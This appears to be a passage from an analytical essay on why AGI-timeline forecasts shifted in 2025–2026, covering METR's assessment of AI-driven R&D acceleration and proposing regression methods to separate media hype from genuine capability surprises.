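
The sharpest revisions came in November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually close access to the company. According to the summary of it in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

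Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three. The estimate also put the speed-up five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The project had lengthened its forecasts in December 2025 largely because it expected AI to speed up progress less, so that modelling change now seemed to have moved the forecasts in the wrong direction.

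A surprise with a 4% chance justifies a large revision, but if the August forecasts were well calibrated, one this big would happen only about once in 25 updates. Either the forecasters were unlucky or they had been too confident that the speed-up would be small. They had seen some evidence for a larger one in an April survey, where Anthropic's employees estimated a fourfold speed-up in their programming on average. Kokotajlo used a twofold speed-up. He had good reason to discount the employees' own estimates, but he may have discounted them too much.

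In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks many people who revised their forecasts in November were correcting an earlier underreaction, since Anthropic and OpenAI had described their progress in similar terms months before. But he worries that others overshot by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that the overshoot was the bigger problem. He points out that faster AI research is evidence about automating AI research, while many people with late AGI dates expected the obstacles to lie elsewhere, such as in collecting data on other kinds of work. Anthropic may also have given its researchers more computing power for experiments. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the growth of that computing power would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI.

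He also doubts the staff's reports of how much AI helps them. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff reported speed-ups of up to 12 times. Tadepalli calculates that even if the speed-up were sevenfold, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the newest models instead of using an older one, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

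The comparison with OpenAI is imperfect because it measures the advantage of new models over an older model rather than over working without AI. But the gap is so wide that the polls are a poor basis for moving an AGI date by years.

Tadepalli's own opinion shows how quickly a person can change their mind. He first wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but by 22 November he had become uncomfortable with it. He attributes the change to time to reflect and to new evidence, including strong new models from Google DeepMind, which suggested that a company could catch up without Anthropic's apparent acceleration.

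Even outsiders who read the report closely cannot know the warranted revision to their forecasts, B in the earlier equations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

### Two turns in two years

Slow adjustment cannot easily explain a quick change of direction. If forecasters close only a quarter of the gap between their forecasts and the evidence every three months, their forecasts will still be due to move later after a year of bad news, and good news must first offset that remaining adjustment. Yet the harder question's median moved seven months earlier between late January and 26 February 2026, within about three weeks of the new programming models' release. A movement that small could be noise, and nearly half of the spring's shortening had been reversed by June. The much larger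 fall in the second half of the year could still include a delayed response to the same models.

Hype can explain the second turn only if there was a second wave of excitement, because forecasts that have corrected an overshoot should otherwise stay where they are. The coding agents and the METR report could have caused one. If they did, and h is 0.5 as in the earlier example, forecasters will later undo a third of their last revision. A third of the 43-month revision is about 14 months, which would return the Metaculus median to the middle of 2031. That would count as evidence of hype only if the median got there faster than passing time alone would take it, and without bad news. If forecasters are still catching up, the median should instead keep moving earlier without further surprises.

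Herding is hardest to assess for November. Cotra (2026) published *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* the day after the METR report, and the AI Futures Project followed four days later. Both were responding to the same public document, so they could have agreed without copying each other. But their analyses were not independent. Cotra thanks Greenblatt for help with her modelling and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments, and Tadepalli's first explainer also used Greenblatt's model. If that model overstates AI's contribution to the acceleration, several forecasts share the error.

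Rational forecasters can reverse direction any number of times, provided that nobody could have predicted the reversals. In 2025 forecasters learned that one route to rapid progress was closed, and in 2026 they learned that companies had made rapid progress anyway. This news is enough to explain why forecasts lengthened and then shortened, but it leaves open whether each revision was the right size.

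## Separating media attention from capability growth by regression

New AI abilities and excitement about them usually arrive together, so it is hard to tell which of them moved the forecasts of 2025 and 2026. If hype drives forecasts, however, they should also move when media attention changes and AI has done nothing unexpected. A regression can look for this by estimating the effect of attention while holding capability fixed:

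r(t) = a + b₀s(t) + b₁s(t−1) + b₂s(t−2) + c₀m(t) + c₁m(t−1) + c₂m(t−2) + e(t)

Here r(t) is the month's revision to the probability of AGI before a fixed date, such as 2040. The surprise s(t) is a newly published capability score minus the score forecasters expected, m(t) is the change in media attention, and e(t) is everything else. The constant a accounts for the probability's slow decline as time passes without AGI.

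Suppose one unit of surprise justifies raising the probability by four points. Sluggish forecasters might raise it by two points at once, then by one and by half a point. A burst of coverage containing nothing new might add three points, which forecasters take back over the next two months. The coefficients would then be:

| Explanation | Capability surprise, same month | Capability surprise, later months | Attention, same month | Attention, later months |
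|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational learning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Underreaction | 2 | 1, then 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Overreaction to real news, with h at 0.5 | 6 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Hype from coverage | 4 | 0 | 3 | −2, then −1 |

The regression can't identify herding, because forecasters who follow a leader a month late look the same in the data as forecasters who are slow to read the news.

An attention effect that never reverses is not necessarily hype. Doms and Morin (2004), in *Consumer Sentiment, the Economy, and the News Media*, found that people are more likely to update their expectations when there is more economic news. Similarly, a headline might prompt an AGI forecaster who has not looked at her forecast for months to read the evidence and correctly move her date, in which case the coverage would reduce underreaction.

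Hype can also occur without a reversal showing up in the lags. When coverage dies down, m(t) is negative, and if forecasts fall at the same time, the regression gives a positive c₀ and no negative lag coefficients. Researchers should therefore add up the whole response of forecasts, from the start of a burst of coverage to its end.

### Attention among investors and households

No published study appears to have run this regression on AGI forecasts. The best comparable evidence is about share prices. *In Search of Attention* (Da, Engelberg and Gao, 2010) measured investors' attention by how often people searched Google for a company's ticker symbol, comparing each week's searches with the median of the previous eight weeks. Shares that drew unusually many searches beat similar shares by more than 0.3 percentage points over the next two weeks, then lost almost all of that gain within the year.

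That is the pattern we would expect from hype, but the explanation doesn't apply to AGI forecasts. Small investors can buy any share but can usually sell only those they own, so attention brings in more buyers than sellers. A forecaster can move her date either way, and pessimistic coverage of AI progress should push it later. Researchers would therefore have to measure the tone of coverage as well as its volume. Tone also affects share prices. According to *An Explainable Market Integrity Monitoring System with Multi-Source Attention Signals* (2026), Tetlock found in 2007 that prices fall after pessimistic news and later recover.

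Households also respond to the tone of news. The San Francisco Fed (2004) summarises Doms and Morin's finding that, in several periods over 25 years, economic reporting pushed consumer sentiment well away from what the economy justified. Boydstun, Highton and Linn (2017) quote the main objection to such findings, that newspapers may describe the economy better than the official indicators do. They still found a substantial link between media tone and economic attitudes after accounting for the indicators, but that doesn't fully answer the objection, because reporters may notice things the indicators miss.

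Attention to AI seems to explain little of what investors do. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) regressed a weekly measure of AI-related share returns on growth in Google searches for "artificial intelligence". Returns were higher when searches grew, but search growth explained only 2.7% of the variation in returns. AGI forecasts could be more sensitive to attention, because traders, unlike most forecasters, can make money by betting against a fad.

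The closest design that uses forecasts is in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which tests whether Metaculus forecasters absorbed the biases of language models. For each of 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out, it compares a forecast from before November 2022 with one from after January 2023. Because the questions are the same in both periods, a change in the set of questions can't be mistaken for a change in forecasts. But all 179 comparisons span the same winter, so they can't separate the effect of attention to ChatGPT from that of anything else that happened then.

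### Measuring attention

A count of news articles depends heavily on which outlets it includes. In the sample analysed in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), BuzzFeed's coverage of AI roughly tripled after ChatGPT's release, while Forbes's grew more than sixfold. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles came from the first six months, before the release. Averaging growth across outlets would give a steadier measure than adding up articles.

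The start date of a media count can also affect how much attention appears to grow. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) counts 173 headlines in November 2022 and far more in December, but the count began on 23 November, so the November total covers only eight days.

Google calculates its search index from a random sample of searches, so repeated downloads differ, though Da and colleagues found that their correlation was usually above 97%. Ambiguous search terms are a bigger problem. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) reports substantial contamination in searches for "attention", which is also the name of a technique used in language models. "AGI" also stands for adjusted gross income, a figure on American tax returns, so searches for it probably rise every spring. That rise could be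 mistaken for interest in new models, because GPT-4 and the models that preceded the 2022 fall in forecast AGI dates all came out in March or April.

Public interest may also be a poor measure of what forecasters pay attention to. The number of comments on a Metaculus question would be a better one, but people often comment because they have just changed their forecast.

Attention can also change who is forecasting. If a burst of coverage brings in newcomers who give early dates and never return, the Metaculus median moves earlier, then drifts back as their forecasts age and lose weight. The regression would show an attention effect that reverses at later lags, as expected under hype, even though nobody had revised a forecast. Following the same people throughout would solve this.

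### Measuring capability as forecasters saw it

METR first published its time horizons in March 2025, and the Epoch Capabilities Index is newer still, so forecasters in 2020 to 2024 could not have reacted to either. Researchers can use these measures as a record of how good the models were, but not of what forecasters knew.

Both measures also change after publication. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks, which cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. In the new series, GPT-5's horizon is more than three and a half hours, but forecasters in August 2025 had seen an estimate of 2 hours 17 minutes. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Epoch AI fits its index to all the scores together, so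 an old model's index score can change when data on other models are added.

The solution is to use each figure as first published, dated to the month of publication. A re-estimate then counts as news, as it should. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* treated the faster trend in METR's January figures as a sign that AGI might be about three years away, although the models themselves had not changed.

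Even the original figures are noisy. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, it grows by about 17% in a month, but the confidence interval for a single model often extends a factor of two in either direction, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Some of that error affects all models alike and cancels out in comparisons between them. The rest could easily exceed a month's surprise. That remaining error is probably largest for the newest models, because they can already do most of the tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the larger task set as nearly saturated.

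To calculate a surprise, researchers also need to know what people expected. The AI Digest survey recorded expectations for five benchmarks, but only once a year. For the months in between, researchers would have to assume that forecasters expected the recent trend to continue.

### How a poor capability measure makes attention look important

Suppose forecasters are rational and ignore the media. They raise their probability of AGI before 2040 by four percentage points when AI does better than expected and lower it by four when it does worse. Researchers can't observe this surprise directly. They have a published capability index, which measures it with error, and a measure of media attention, which also tracks it imperfectly.

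| Month | True surprise | Published surprise | Change in attention | Revision (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +2 | +2 | +4 |
| 2 | +1 | +2 | 0 | +4 |
| 3 | +1 | 0 | +2 | +4 |
| 4 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +4 |
| 5 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| 6 | −1 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| 7 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| 8 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −4 |

Regressing the revisions on the true surprise and attention gives the correct coefficients, 4 and 0. If researchers use the published surprise instead, both coefficients are 1.33, and attention seems to matter as much as capability. This happens because attention is a proxy for the progress that the index missed. In months 3 and 6, the index shows no surprise, yet forecasts moved in the same direction as attention.

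More data would not help, because repeating these eight months for 20 years would leave the coefficients at 1.33 and make the false result look more certain. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) gives the everyday example of ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather. When they simulated 120 days and controlled for people's rough ratings of the heat, ice cream sales still appeared to predict deaths in 92% of their simulations. In the simulated data they plotted, controlling for recorded temperatures removed the link.

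They recommend statistical models that allow for measurement error. Researchers who don't know how large the error is can still calculate how large it would have to be to explain away their result. In the table, the attention effect disappears if half the variance in the published surprises is error. That much error is quite plausible for a monthly change in METR's time horizon.

A later reversal in forecasts would be better evidence of hype than their initial response to media attention. If attention is only a proxy for real progress, rational forecasters have no reason to undo their revisions.

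### Trends, feedback and a handful of events

Media coverage of AI and the forecast probability of AGI before 2040 both rose after 2020, but two series that wander or trend often look related when they are not. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) simulated 100 pairs of unrelated random walks with 50 observations each, about as many as four years of monthly forecasts. A standard test at the 5% level found a relationship in 76 of the pairs, but in only 8 when they used the changes in each series instead of the levels.

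They also cite a real example, in which a regression explained 99% of the variation in the level of British consumption but none of the variation in its changes. This is why the regression above uses revisions rather than the forecasts themselves.

Using revisions reduces the problem but may not remove it. Granger, Hyung and Jeon (1998), in *Spurious Regressions with Stationary Series*, simulated unrelated series that had no trend but changed slowly. When each series had a correlation of 0.75 with its own previous value, about 30% of regressions found a false relationship, however long the series were. The sluggish forecasters in the earlier example, who closed a quarter of the gap each period, had revisions with the same correlation.

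The false positive rate fell to about 5% when one of the two series had no such persistence. Researchers can therefore predict each month's attention from earlier months and keep only the unpredicted part. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) does this for news about AI risk and checks that its main result holds in the period before ChatGPT, when coverage was much lower.

Granger and colleagues recommend adding lagged values, such as last month's revision, to the regression. But if forecasters underreact, last month's revision will pick up much of the effect that would otherwise appear in the lagged capability surprises. Someone who looked only at the coefficients on those surprises could wrongly conclude that forecasters had adjusted at once.

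Forecasts also generate media coverage. Leong's 2023 post was entirely about the new Metaculus medians and suggested that they might be the "fire alarm" for AGI. *AI 2027* drew so much coverage that 80,000 Hours, which made a popular video about it, thinks it changed the mood around AI. If forecasts move first and articles follow within the same month, the regression will wrongly attribute the change in forecasts to the articles. Weekly data would help show which came first, and researchers could leave out articles about forecasts.

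The shortage of independent events is harder to fix. The years 2021 to 2024 provide 48 months of data to estimate seven coefficients, but most of the large surprises and bursts of coverage came in four clusters, around the releases of spring 2022, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the first reasoning models. That is too few to estimate the coefficients reliably. At a minimum, researchers should repeat the analysis with each cluster left out in turn, because the winter of ChatGPT's release alone could determine the sign of the attention effect.

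### Attention without progress, and progress without attention

A cleaner approach is to look for attention that rose for reasons unrelated to capability. A famous case from medicine involves the biotechnology company EntreMed. In November 1997, *Nature* published results in mice that bore on cancer drugs linked to the company, and its shares rose 28% to $15.25, according to Time's *The Hope, the Hype*. About six months later, The New York Times ran a much more excited story about the research, and the shares passed $80 before ending the week at $33.25. Medical Economics' *Attention grabbing* notes that the same newspaper had covered the *Nature* results when they came out, with very little effect. The later story added enthusiastic quotes from scientists, which investors may have taken for new evidence, though one of the scientists denied making the statement attributed to him.

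ChatGPT's release partly separates media attention from capability growth, because it brought enormous coverage of abilities that insiders already knew about. The Metaculus median for weakly general AI moved much less in the days after the release than it had in spring 2022, before the surge in coverage. If public attention were the main influence on these forecasters, ChatGPT should have had the larger immediate effect. But their own attention may have risen at different times from the public's, since people who forecast AGI read about new models long before most newspapers cover them.

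*AI 2027* is another candidate for separating attention from capability, because it attracted attention without any new AI system. But Metaculus users expected about the same wait for weakly general AI in July 2025, three months after the scenario came out, as they had in January. A brief effect could have come and gone between the two readings.

GPT-5 provides a test in the other direction. 80,000 Hours describes a widespread media story that the model was a massive failure, while Epoch's index put it on the recent trend. Between July and October 2025, the same Metaculus median moved five months later, two months more than the time that had passed. Gloomy coverage could explain those two months. But forecasters who, like Greenblatt, had hoped for above-trend progress also had good reason to move their dates later.

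When Claude Code went viral over the winter holidays of 2025, attention and evidence again increased together, because many people were trying it for the first time and finding out what it could do. The episode was therefore not a pure attention shock, even though the product had already been on sale for months.

These cases are too few and too ambiguous to estimate an effect. Researchers could get many more by replacing the single AGI question with hundreds of narrower AI questions. In any month, some topics get heavy coverage and others get little, sometimes only because an election or a war has filled the news. Comparing forecast revisions across questions within the same month would remove the effect of anything that moved all AI forecasts at once. If the questions settled within months, researchers could also check whether forecasts became more or less accurate after a burst of coverage.
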